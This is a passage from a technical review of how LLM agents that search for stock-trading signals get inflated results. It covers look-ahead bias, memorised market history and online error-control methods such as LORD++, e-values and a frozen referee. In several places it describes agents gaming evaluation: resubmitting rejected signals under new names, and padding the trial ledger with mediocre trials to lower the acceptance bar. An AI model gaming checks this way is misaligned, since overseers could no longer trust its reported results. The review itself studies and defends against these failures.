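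Two errors caused nearly all the inflation in the Sharpe ratio. The first was using centred moving averages, which included prices up to three days after the decision. For a simple regression model on US stocks with a five-day horizon, this raised the ratio from 0.68 to about 20. The second was computing the signal from a day's high, low, closing price and volume, then assuming a purchase at that day's open. This raised the ratio to about 22. Three other errors, including scaling the inputs with averages from the whole sample, added about 0.1 or less on average across four more complex models.

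Zhang and colleagues also show a quick check for the first error. They altered the data after the decision date and recomputed the earlier scores. The clean scores stayed the same, while the scores from centred averages changed. Anyone running a search can apply this check to every candidate, because a valid score can't depend on later data.

The check misses the second error, in which the signal uses only data up to the day's close but the backtest assumes a purchase before all that data is available. To expose this error, the researchers replaced that day's later prices and volume with values known at the open, and the Sharpe ratio collapsed.

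### Restricting the agent's features

Making look-ahead impossible is safer than searching for it afterwards. Gencay's agent can use only features from an approved list, which excludes any that rely on future data. The agent can shift a data series back in time but not forward, and the backtest starts every position the day after the signal. Telling the agent in a prompt to avoid look-ahead is a weaker safeguard, because code the agent writes could still read future prices. The drawback, as with any fixed vocabulary, is that the agent can't propose anything outside the list.

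When an agent writes its own formulas, someone has to check whether they use future data. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, four language models each reviewed 30 formulas and judged all of them clean. The researchers also inspected the code by hand. The models' unanimous verdict would be stronger evidence if they had also caught some leaky formulas planted among the real ones.

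A backtest must also withhold company accounts and news until the time they were published. A company whose quarter ends on March 31 usually reports its earnings in late April or May, so a signal that uses them on April 1 relies on information that was not yet public. Gencay's system rejects any plan that uses outside events without a suitable delay. This check does not help if the database holds revised figures instead of those first published, or records the wrong publication time.

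The choice of stocks can leak future information too. Gencay drew the US stocks from a fixed, current list, and only eight of them left the market during the sample. The list therefore mostly excluded companies that failed, which makes strategies that buy stocks look better. Gencay acknowledges this and points out that the strategies failed anyway.

### When the model has read about the holdout years

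None of these restrictions covers what a language model learned in training. Its training data end at the training cutoff and include articles written long after the events they describe. If the holdout years fall before the cutoff, the model may have been trained on information about them before the first trial. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates memorised outcomes from a subtler form of leakage, in which the model absorbed evidence correlated with the outcome. That evidence can bias a forecast even if the model can't recall the outcome.

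In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, only a company's name, ticker and a date. They asked whether the stock rose or fell that day and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down" measures how much it appears to recall.

The clearest example is Kodak, which announced a $765 million government loan on July 28, 2020. Its shares traded up about 318% the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". Across companies, average recall was well above zero in the years before the cutoff and almost zero in the year after it.

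Gao and colleagues then had the model predict next-day returns from news headlines. Each one-step increase in its rating of a headline was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. That effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, about a third, when recall was one standard deviation stronger. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall no longer made a significant difference.

The test needs the model's answer probabilities, which not every provider reveals. It may miss cases where the model answers "unknown" but its memory still affects how it interprets a headline. Recall could also be strongest for heavily covered companies, whose headlines may be more informative. The lack of an effect after the cutoff is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from a single year.

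### Profit Mirage

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks before and after a training cutoff. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The test periods were the second and third quarters of 2021 and the last two quarters of 2024, and the market rose by about 13% to 14% in each.

Every agent did much worse in the later period. Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%, and total returns by 50% to 72%.

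Memory probably explains only part of the drop. Six months is a short period for measuring a Sharpe ratio, and the five agents shared one model and one market. Their developers may also have tuned them on earlier data, which is ordinary data snooping.

The other experiments in the study give more direct evidence of memory. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023. They averaged 85% on questions about prices on particular dates and 90% on questions about price trends. The researchers also trained two small models on stock data from 2020 to 2022. One model's accuracy on the first half of 2022 rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%, but accuracy fell by about a fifth on data they had not seen.

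### FINSABER

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two of the same agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over more years and more stocks. Their test framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that were later delisted.

FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla in an evaluation that covered a few well-known stocks over six months. A re-run of that evaluation gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Over a longer period, FinMem's ratio on Tesla was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 from holding the stock. On Netflix, holding the stock gave 0.62, FinMem 0.29 and FinAgent −0.51.

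The researchers then chose the stocks by rule. When they picked five at random for each test window, 91 in all, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for FinAgent. When they picked stocks with strong past returns, the three figures were 0.38, 0.03 and 0.10.

Nearly all of these years fall before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the agents did badly even where the model could have remembered the outcome. Much of the original advantage probably came from testing a few famous stocks over a short period, though those are also the stocks a model is most likely to remember.

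### Testing only after the training cutoff

The most direct remedy is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, but there is not much of it. With one year of data, a signal needs a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 to pass a single one-sided test at the 5% level, and a signal with a true ratio of 1.0 passes only about a quarter of the time. Each newer model also has a later cutoff, which leaves less clean data.

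The model's training cutoff may be unclear. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading, 75 of which had a trading test. Of those 75, 29 did not make clear whether the test came after the cutoff, and another 22 used test periods that fell at least partly before it. Of these 51 papers, 50 did not control for the problem. Language models coded the papers, which came from one curated collection, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Internet access can also expose a model to later information, even if its cutoff precedes the test. Live testing avoids these problems because the returns do not exist yet.

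### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to replace company names and dates with codes, so the model can't connect the data to anything it remembers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tried this on Chinese stocks, giving agents only prices, volumes and figures computed from them. With real names, one model called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", which was not in its data. With codes, it discussed only returns and volatility.

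To check whether the disguise worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 disguised cases. The best model included the right company among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Hiding names and dates changed the model's explanations much more than its returns. When the model could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. The test windows lasted only about 43 trading days, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect of memory.

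The method is harder to apply to news, where the story itself can identify the company. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a system that also replaces the names of subsidiaries and products. Hiding names removes cues, but, as *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) points out, the information stays in the model's parameters. An agent that sees a market crash followed by a rapid recovery may still recognise 2020. Hiding names also removes legitimate knowledge, such as a company's industry.

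### Models with dated training data

Researchers can also train a model only on text published before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports that look-ahead bias was relatively modest in its setting, so the large drops reported in *Profit Mirage* may not occur in every task.

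These models are much weaker than current ones. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its performance on language tasks approaches that of LLaMA-7B, from 2023. That may be enough to score news, but probably not to run a long signal search. The method also relies on correct dates, but a web page with an old date may contain later edits.

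### Whether formulas leak less than forecasts

A signal search is probably less exposed to leaks than forecasting each stock, because the model only proposes a formula. A rule that ranks 500 stocks by their past-year return is too simple to store the fact that Kodak soared in July 2020.

The model can still choose a formula because it has read that similar ones worked in the holdout years. Suppose it knows which of the 316 published factors that Harvey and Liu cite did best on a five-year holdout, and proposes that one. A Bonferroni correction for all 316 covers this choice, but it raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.74 to 1.61. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would pass only about 9% of the time. The correction also doesn't cover parameters the model adjusts from memory or new combinations of the 316 factors.

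*Profit Mirage* reports an experiment in which the model wrote trading code for a single stock instead of choosing the trades itself. The researchers altered the market data from before the cutoff to see whether the trades would change. For Apple, 62% of the code's decisions stayed the same, compared with 66% to 86% for six agents that traded directly. Li, Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a high level of leakage, but a simple trend rule would also often give the same answer after small price changes, so the figure does not prove that the code relied on memory. Their full system reduced the figure to 31%, partly because its last step selects strategies whose decisions change when the data is altered.

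Scoring text with a model can also leak future information. Sury argues in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that asking whether an executive sounded evasive on an earnings call leaks much less than asking whether the stock will rise. The question about evasiveness can still leak, because the model may have read later commentary on whether the executive was telling the truth. Sury expects the problem to be worse for large, heavily covered companies and suggests giving smaller ones more weight in validation.

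Formulas have a practical advantage because a frozen formula no longer depends on the language model. The researcher can compute the signal on any later data and upgrade the model without contaminating that test. An agent that makes each trade itself needs the model for every decision, so a newer model requires a new test on data from after its own training cutoff.

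## Testing signals on data that arrives after they are proposed

The cleanest test of a signal uses returns that did not exist when the agent submitted it. If an agent submits a formula on March 1 and a program scores it only on returns from March 2 onwards, the agent cannot have fitted the formula to those returns, however many backtests it ran or how much market history it learned in training. This removes both adaptive reuse and training contamination, and only the submitted signals count as trials.

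Once the new returns have been used to score the signals already submitted, the agent can search them for its next proposals, as long as they are never used to score a signal submitted later. In their batch experiments, He and colleagues used this ordering and got confidence intervals 17% to 19% narrower than those from agents that searched on the first three batches and estimated the effect on the other seven.

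The argument holds only if whoever proposes the signal knows nothing about the returns used to score it. A live test meets this condition, but a historical replay may not. In a replay, the researcher has the agent propose signals as if it were, say, 2016, then reveals the later returns one day at a time. A language model trained on text from those years may have learned which kinds of signal worked. Using a simple script instead doesn't remove the problem, because the people who wrote its list of signals remember what worked.

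Multiple testing remains a problem on fresh data. People also tend to check a running test every day and stop when it looks good, which gives each worthless signal many chances to pass.

### Error budgets for a stream of tests

Bonferroni and BH need the total number of tests, but an agent that keeps testing indefinitely has no fixed total. The simplest solution is to split the 5% error rate over an endless series of tests, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. By the tenth test the threshold is 0.005%, and almost no signal passes.

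Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets the budget recover. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes it as a game in which the researcher starts with some wealth and stakes an amount φ before each test, which sets the p-value threshold at φ/(1 + φ). The researcher loses the stake if the signal fails, and gets it back plus a reward of α, usually 5%, if the signal passes. The reward is justified because the FDR is a share of accepted signals, so each new acceptance leaves room for slightly more false ones.

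LORD, which comes from *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), replaces the free choice of stake with a schedule. In the improved version, LORD++, the threshold for test t is

α_t = w₀ γ(t) + (α − w₀) γ(t − τ₁) + α × [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

Here w₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the tests that passed before test t, and γ is a decreasing schedule that sums to one. The reward for each acceptance is spread over later tests on this schedule. The first acceptance earns less than the others because the denominator in the FDR calculation is always at least one, so the first acceptance doesn't increase it.

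The table shows both methods applied to five signals with α = 5%. Alpha-investing starts with wealth of 0.04 and stakes half of what remains on each test. LORD++ uses w₀ = 0.025 and a schedule of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which falls faster than the usual schedule but is easy to check by hand.

| Test | p-value | Wealth before the test | Alpha-investing threshold | Passes? | LORD++ threshold | Passes? |
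|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.0196 | no | 0.0125 | no |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.0099 | yes | 0.0063 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.070 | 0.0338 | yes | 0.0156 | yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.0566 | no | 0.0328 | no |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.0291 | yes | 0.0164 | no |

Bonferroni over five tests would accept only the second signal. After two acceptances, the alpha-investing threshold is looser than the 5% threshold of an uncorrected test. Early failures tighten it, and after ten straight failures from the start it would be about 0.00002. An agent should therefore submit its strongest candidates first.

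*SAFFRON* (2018) saves budget by estimating how many of the tested signals are worthless. It starts with a smaller budget but uses none of it on tests whose p-value falls below a cutoff, typically 0.5. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON found more real effects than LORD++ once more than about 5% of the hypotheses were real. A search with 20 real signals in 1,000, or 2%, is below that level. Another variant, ADDIS, ignores p-values above 0.5, which helps when many candidates have negative true returns, as signals often do after trading costs.

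The original alpha-investing rule controls only the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false acceptances divided by the expected number of acceptances. LORD++ and SAFFRON control the FDR itself if the p-values of worthless signals are independent of each other and of all other p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends this guarantee to cases where nearby tests are positively dependent.

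Even the weaker condition is hard to meet with trading signals. If two reversal signals are submitted a month apart and each is tested over the following year, their test periods overlap by eleven months, so chance affects both results in almost the same way. Testing signals on separate years would avoid the overlap but would allow only one test a year. Gençay used a stopping rule modelled on alpha-investing in a search that reused the same backtest data, and claimed no FDR guarantee because the trials were dependent.

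### Evidence as betting capital

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff from betting one unit of capital on the signal, at odds that are at best fair if the signal is worthless. Turning one unit into 20 is then strong evidence that the signal is real.

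An e-process is this capital followed over time. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a worthless signal's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If that capital could reach 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish, on average, with more than the one unit they started with, which a fair game rules out. Because the bound covers every point in time, checking the capital daily does not raise the false positive rate above α.

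An ordinary t-test does not protect against repeated checking. Qu and colleagues simulated a market in which one rule ran a t-test every day after the first 60 days and accepted a signal the first time its p-value fell to 5%. The rule accepted about 0.31 worthless signals per submission.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts BH to e-values for testing many signals at once. The resulting procedure, e-BH, controls the FDR under any dependence between the signals, without the correction factor that BY needs.

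*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) extends e-BH to signals that arrive one by one. Each signal i gets a weight γᵢ in advance, and the weights sum to at most one. The procedure finds the largest k for which at least k signals have capital of 1/(kαγᵢ) or more, and accepts those signals. The required capital falls as more signals pass, so a signal that falls short in May can pass in August because others passed in June. The procedure never revokes an acceptance.

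If k signals are accepted, each makes up 1/k of the accepted set, and under the acceptance rule 1/k is at most αγᵢ times the signal's capital. A worthless signal's expected capital is at most 1, so it adds at most αγᵢ to the FDR. Summing over all worthless signals gives an FDR of at most α. The proof requires no assumption about dependence between signals, because expected values add even when the signals are related.

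### A frozen referee

Qu and colleagues combined these tools into a referee for agents that search for signals. The agent may propose anything from a fixed library of signal families and parameter settings, but it cannot touch the program that judges the proposals, the data or the decision log. The referee works as follows:

1. The agent submits a signal, which takes one of 2,000 slots.
2. From the next trading day, the program computes the signal's daily rank-IC, written X, across the stock universe.
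3. It stakes a fraction λ of the signal's capital on a positive rank-IC, so each day the capital is multiplied by 1 + λX. It sets λ before seeing the day's result, from the signal's earlier results since submission, and caps it at about 0.8.
4. It admits the signal when the capital reaches N/(kα), where N is the number of slots and k counts the signals that clear the bar.
5. After admission, a second set of bets checks whether the signal has decayed.

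With λ = 0.8, a rank-IC of 0.05 raises a signal's capital by 4%, and a rank-IC of −0.05 lowers it by 4%. With 2,000 slots and α = 5%, the program admits one signal if its capital is at least 40,000, or two if each has at least 20,000. If signal A has 45,000 and signal B has 25,000, the program admits both. If B has only 15,000, it admits A alone.

Near-copies can't push the FDR above 5%, since each copy takes its own slot and must pass its own bet. But every accepted copy makes it easier for unrelated signals to be accepted, as in BH. The program can merge near-copies into one candidate, though Qu and colleagues did not do this in the reported experiments.

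A signal's daily rank-IC often resembles the previous day's, so a worthless signal can have a positive expected rank-IC after a good day, and a bet that adapts to recent results can profit from this. Over ten years, betting on the raw series admitted 6.0% of worthless signals when the correlation between consecutive days was 0.2 and 15.4% when it was 0.4, against a nominal 5%. The program therefore "whitens" the series by subtracting the previous day's rank-IC times the estimated correlation, which reduced the error rates to 2.0% and 2.4%. The evidence for this reduction comes from simulation. The proof covers only signals whose whitened rank-IC has an expected value of zero or less given the past.

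Whitening slows admission. With a stake limit of 0.5 and a bar of 20, the median time to accept a signal with a rank-IC of 0.03 was 238 days without autocorrelation and 384 days with an autocorrelation of 0.4.

To retire decayed signals, the program starts a new bet against each admitted signal every day, because decay can begin on any day. These bets gain capital when the signal's edge is below a viability threshold of 0.015. When their total capital reaches 1,260, the program drops the signal. A healthy signal lasts at least 1,260 trading days on average before a false alarm, but this guarantee puts almost no limit on the chance of a false alarm in a single ten-year run. In simulations, the median delay in detecting real decay was 204 to 322 days, and false alarms affected at most 1.5% of healthy signals over ten years unless autocorrelation was strong.

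### Who proposes and who judges

Qu and colleagues tested each of three proposers with each of four referees. The proposers were a script that cycled through the signal families, a bandit algorithm that favoured families with recent successes, and an LLM. The referees were the frozen one and three leaky ones based on common shortcuts: the daily t-test described above, a betting test whose threshold fell as a signal got older, and a rule that admitted every signal after 126 trading days.

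The real-data experiment used CSI 500 stocks, an index of Chinese companies, from January 2015 to August 2026. The LLM was a Gemini model. Each campaign ran for seven to ten years with four submissions every 21 trading days, and the signals came from the momentum, short-term reversal, volatility and liquidity families. The table gives the average number of false admissions per campaign.

| Referee | Script | Bandit | LLM |
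|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 11.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Daily t-test | 86.2 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Bar that drops with age | 105.2 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| No test | 196.0 | 189.8 | 78.0 |

A signal counts as "false" here if its average rank-IC from submission to the end of the campaign was below 0.015, which Qu and colleagues chose as a rough break-even level, so a false signal can still have a small edge. The frozen referee's guarantee concerns signals with no edge at all. It admitted no signals with a negative average rank-IC, while the leaky referees under the script admitted 11, 32 and 91 of them per campaign.

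The size of the frozen referee's advantage depends on how a false admission is defined. The period used to decide whether an admission is false includes the days on which the referee made its decision, which favours a referee that admits late. Counting only the days after admission raises the frozen referee's figure under the script from 11.7 to 17.6, compared with 91 to 196 for the leaky referees. The break-even rank-IC also varies by family. It is twice the trading cost times daily turnover, divided by the return earned per unit of rank-IC, which comes to 0.012 for liquidity signals and 0.074 for short-term reversal. With each family's own break-even, the frozen referee still has the fewest false admissions, but only by a factor of two or three, with 96 against 180 to 276 for the others.

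In the simulated market, where the true value of each signal was known, the frozen referee admitted no worthless signals in any run. The leaky referees admitted 0.26 to 0.85 worthless signals per submission, regardless of the proposer. When Qu and colleagues let a proposer resubmit rejected signals under new names, additional worthless signals passed the daily t-test and the dropping bar, but none passed the frozen referee.

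The LLM found more good signals than the script. Under the frozen referee, 47% of its submissions had an edge above the threshold and were still in use at the end, compared with 40% for the script and 47% for the bandit. But the replay may have violated the condition that the proposer knows nothing about later returns. Qu and colleagues note that the LLM beat the bandit mainly before 2020, and take this as a sign that leakage was not the cause. This evidence is weak because a model that remembered which families worked would also have its biggest advantage early, before the bandit had learned anything.

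A more demanding baseline is a researcher who tests each signal once, 500 trading days after submission, and applies BH. On the same script submissions, this procedure made 16.4 false admissions, close to the frozen referee's 11.7. With a larger library of nine families, it made 41.4 and the referee made 9.8, because many of the added signals had a small positive edge that a 500-day test can detect but that falls short of the much higher betting threshold.

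### How long a signal waits

The waiting time follows from how fast the capital grows. If a signal's daily rank-IC has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of its capital grows by about λμ − λ²σ²/2 a day. The expected wait in trading days is therefore

T ≈ ln(N / (kα)) / (λμ − λ²σ²/2)

Qu and colleagues put σ at about 0.12. The first admission requires total log growth of ln(40,000), or about 10.6. With μ = 0.03 and λ = 0.8, the daily growth is 0.024 − 0.0046 = 0.0194, so the wait is 10.6 / 0.0194, or about 546 trading days. With μ = 0.015 and the same λ, the daily growth is 0.0074 and the wait is about 1,434 trading days, more than five years.

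| Average daily rank-IC | One signal alone (bar of 20) | Hundredth admission (bar of 400) | First admission (bar of 40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 154 days | 309 days | 546 days |
| 0.020 | 263 days | 526 days | 930 days |
| 0.015 | 405 days | 810 days | 1,434 days |

For a weak signal with a rank-IC of 0.015, even the best possible stake would cut the wait only from 1,434 days to 1,356. Reserving fewer slots would help a little more. The campaigns used only about 490 of the 2,000 reserved slots, and a threshold set for 490 would have shortened the wait by 72 days at a rank-IC of 0.03 and by about 190 days at 0.015.

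Part of the wait comes from being able to check the results every day. An ordinary one-sided test at a level of 0.05/2,000, run once on a date fixed in advance, would have an even chance of accepting the 0.03 signal after about 263 days and the 0.015 signal after about 1,050 days.

Betting on a portfolio's returns instead of the signal's rank-IC would take much longer. With the best possible stake, the wait in years is about 2 ln(bar) / SR², where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would need about six years to reach a bar of 20 and 21 years to reach 40,000. Rank-IC is far less noisy because it uses every stock in the universe each day. A daily rank-IC with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.12 is equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4. But a high rank-IC does not guarantee a profit after costs.

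### Why the certified portfolio earned less

After costs, the portfolio of signals that the frozen referee admitted had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50, depending on the start year and proposer. The portfolio of all proposed signals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.59 to 0.77. The return on the portfolio of admitted signals, after allowing for standard risk factors, was not significantly different from zero, and its DSR was between 0.49 and 0.69.

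One reason is that the median good signal took about 500 trading days to be admitted, while the ungated portfolio was already invested. Waiting does the most harm when edges fade. In the nine-family library, the value, quality and growth signals stopped working after 2020, and nearly all of the certified portfolio's holding periods fell after that date. Volatility and liquidity signals kept their edge, so waiting for them did little harm.

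The other reason is that the test favors the wrong signals. Short-term reversal has a strong daily rank-IC and passes quickly, but it requires so much trading that it earns little after costs. Momentum has a daily rank-IC of only 0.001 and is profitable only if the investor holds the stocks for a month or longer. In the 2016 campaigns, the ungated portfolio held 892 momentum signals, which earned 1.69 basis points a day before trading costs, while the certified portfolio held only six.

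Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the frozen referee with the 500-day test. The average wait was almost the same, but the Sharpe ratio on the same submissions rose from 0.40–0.49 to 0.59–0.65. The 500-day test admitted fewer reversal signals and more momentum signals. In the 2016 campaigns, this change closed 0.20 of the 0.34 gap. A separate calculation attributed 0.23 of the same gap to the wait, so the two causes overlap. They conclude that the test should measure returns over the period for which the investor will hold the stocks. Switching off retirement changed the Sharpe ratio by at most 0.01, even though the program had retired some reversal signals that later recovered.

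### When the wait is worth it

The comparison favors the ungated portfolio because most of its signals were good. The script with no test admitted 398 signals, of which 202 had a rank-IC above 0.015 and only 91 had a negative one. They come from families that researchers have published and studied for years. An agent that writes its own formulas will probably have a much lower hit rate, and if only 2% of its signals are real, trading all of them for two years means paying transaction costs on the other 98%. A long test is therefore most useful when few candidates are real, each is expensive to trade, and the edge is likely to outlast the test.

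Backtests on old data can shorten the wait by deciding which signals to submit and how much weight each one gets, as long as the weights are fixed before the new returns arrive. Suppose ten favoured signals share half the total weight, so each has a weight of 0.05. The threshold for each of them falls from 40,000 to 400, and a favoured signal with a rank-IC of 0.03 takes about 309 days to reach it instead of 546. The threshold for the other signals doubles.

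Returns from after the model's training cutoff can also count towards the wait, if nobody has shown them to the agent. A model whose training data ended 18 months ago gives a head start of about 378 trading days. The referee's guarantee doesn't depend on what the investor holds, so the investor can put a small amount of money into promising signals while the test runs.

If the decision has a known date, such as a fund launch in two years, testing once on that date with BH is simpler and needs less data. Betting is better when signals keep arriving and the investor wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong.

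### The same tests on other hypotheses

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses stated in words, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". One LLM agent designs an experiment from descriptions of the available data sets, without seeing the data. Another runs it and reports a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value, for example 0.5/√p. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive experiments to get its betting capital, and accepts the hypothesis when the capital reaches 1/α.

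For ZAP70, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1.0, so the capital fell to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which converts to an e-value of 5.33 and raised the capital to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the capital appears to have halved. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the capital to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for α = 10%.

On three benchmarks, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of false hypotheses, close to the 10% target, while combining the p-values with Fisher's method accepted 17% to 31%. The error rate depended on the model, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 78% on one benchmark, far above the theoretical limit. This can happen because the guarantee fails if the agent's p-values are wrong or its experiments don't bear on the hypothesis. POPPER also assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data, which would often be false for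 historical stock returns. It tests one hypothesis at a time, so a search over many signals would still need a method such as online e-BH.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses betting to test an agent's changes to itself. In its experiments, small language models revise their own instructions for solving maths problems. For each proposed change, PACE runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It bets half its capital on the new version each time the results differ, and accepts the change when the capital reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough.

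In a test with one real improvement available, a simple rule of keeping every change that raised the score gave 30% to 42% false acceptances. PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else in five runs, but so did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE accepted fewer than one.

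*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar gate, with a fixed error budget, to a coding agent's changes. With two strong models, the full system solved four or five more of 52 software tasks than a control, but those gains came from extra search and checking steps, so they provide little evidence about the gate itself.

PACE lacks the protection that new data gives a signal search. Its 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a hundred worthless changes could produce five false acceptances on average. It also adaptively reuses the same 40 problems in every round, which can make the bets unfair. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and relies on the experiments to show that the damage is small. Lonkar instead requires a fresh sample for every frozen change. In a signal search, the market adds one day of data to that sample each trading day.

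## Building the correction into the agent's search loop

Testing on new returns takes years, so most candidates must be discarded first. Researchers usually let the agent finish its search and then deflate its best result for data snooping. They can instead update the correction after every trial and use it to decide which candidates to accept and when to stop. Gençay's August and November studies each tried one of these approaches.

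### Correcting after the search

In August, Gencay had GPT-4.1 write 100 strategies for US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best was a contrarian rule that combined recent price moves with unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The ledger held 102 trials, so the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21. The strategy's DSR was therefore 0.86, below the 0.95 threshold. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

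The PBO was only 0.01 despite this failure, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner still ranked above them.

Claude Sonnet 5 did no better in the same kind of search. Its best strategy had a ratio of 0.44 on the search data and −0.33 afterwards. Five shorter GPT-4.1 searches all ended with volatility-breakout rules, which trade when prices leave their usual range. These rules had ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 in the later years, but their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. Holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so the later profits are weak evidence of skill.

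To check that the test didn't reject everything, Gencay also ran a search on 39 exchange-traded funds, with 2017 to 2025 held out. A strategy was certified if the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio excluded zero. Two passive benchmarks passed, an S&P 500 fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 and an equal mix of all 39 funds with 0.71. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on the held-out data. The benchmarks were easier to certify because they hadn't been selected by a search and stock prices rose strongly over those nine years. Their certification shows that the test can pass a strategy, but not that it can detect a signal with predictive skill.

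The test also rejected a strategy that may well have a real edge. Time-series momentum, which holds each fund only while its price trend is up, returned 55% over the nine years with a ratio of 0.49, but its interval ran from −0.13 to 1.24. Nine years of data is too little to show that a ratio of that size is above zero.

### A bar that moves with the ledger

In the November study, Gençay recomputed the best ratio expected from luck after every trial and used it as a live bar:

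bar = √(the larger of V and a fixed floor) × K(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios in the ledger so far, N is the nominal number of trials, and K(N) is the count factor, the bracketed term in the DSR formula. K(N) is 2.07 for 30 trials and 2.53 for 100.

A candidate becomes the new best only if it beats the previous best and its Sharpe ratio exceeds the current bar. The bar keeps changing, so the system checks the best candidate again at the end, against the complete ledger. If the candidate fails, the system reports "no certifiable discovery".

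This rule is much looser than requiring a DSR of 0.95, because a signal exactly at the bar has a DSR of 0.5. The August strategy, with a ratio of 1.69 and a final bar of 1.21, would have passed. When an agent tests 100 independent worthless signals, the best one exceeds the bar in about 43% of searches, because the bar is only the average best result from such a search. The live bar can therefore screen signals, but another method has to control the error rate.

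### How padding lowers the bar

The agent can affect the bar through the trials it adds. Gençay proved that a mediocre trial usually lowers it, an effect called variance dilution. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose the ledger holds N trials, and the agent adds one whose Sharpe ratio equals their average.
2. The sum of squared deviations from the average doesn't change, but the divisor in the variance rises from N − 1 to N. The spread, which is the square root of the variance, therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
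3. The count factor grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N).
4. With more than a few trials, ln N is well above 1. The spread falls faster than the count factor rises, and the bar drops.

Take a ledger of 30 trials with an average ratio of zero and a spread of 0.50. The bar is 0.50 × 2.07, or 1.04. One more trial with a ratio of zero cuts the spread to 0.492 and raises the count factor to 2.09, so the bar falls to 1.03. That is a small change, but it accumulates:

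| Ledger | Spread | Count factor | Plain bar | Bar with a floor of 0.35 on the spread | Bar with a floor of 0.45 | Bar that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trials | 0.50 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 30 more with a ratio of zero | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 60 more with a ratio of zero | 0.29 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

A signal with a ratio of 0.9 fails the plain bar at 30 trials and passes it at 60, although the evidence for the signal is the same. Once the ledger holds a few dozen trials, adding any candidate within roughly one spread of the average tends to lower the bar.

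### A floor and a bar that never falls

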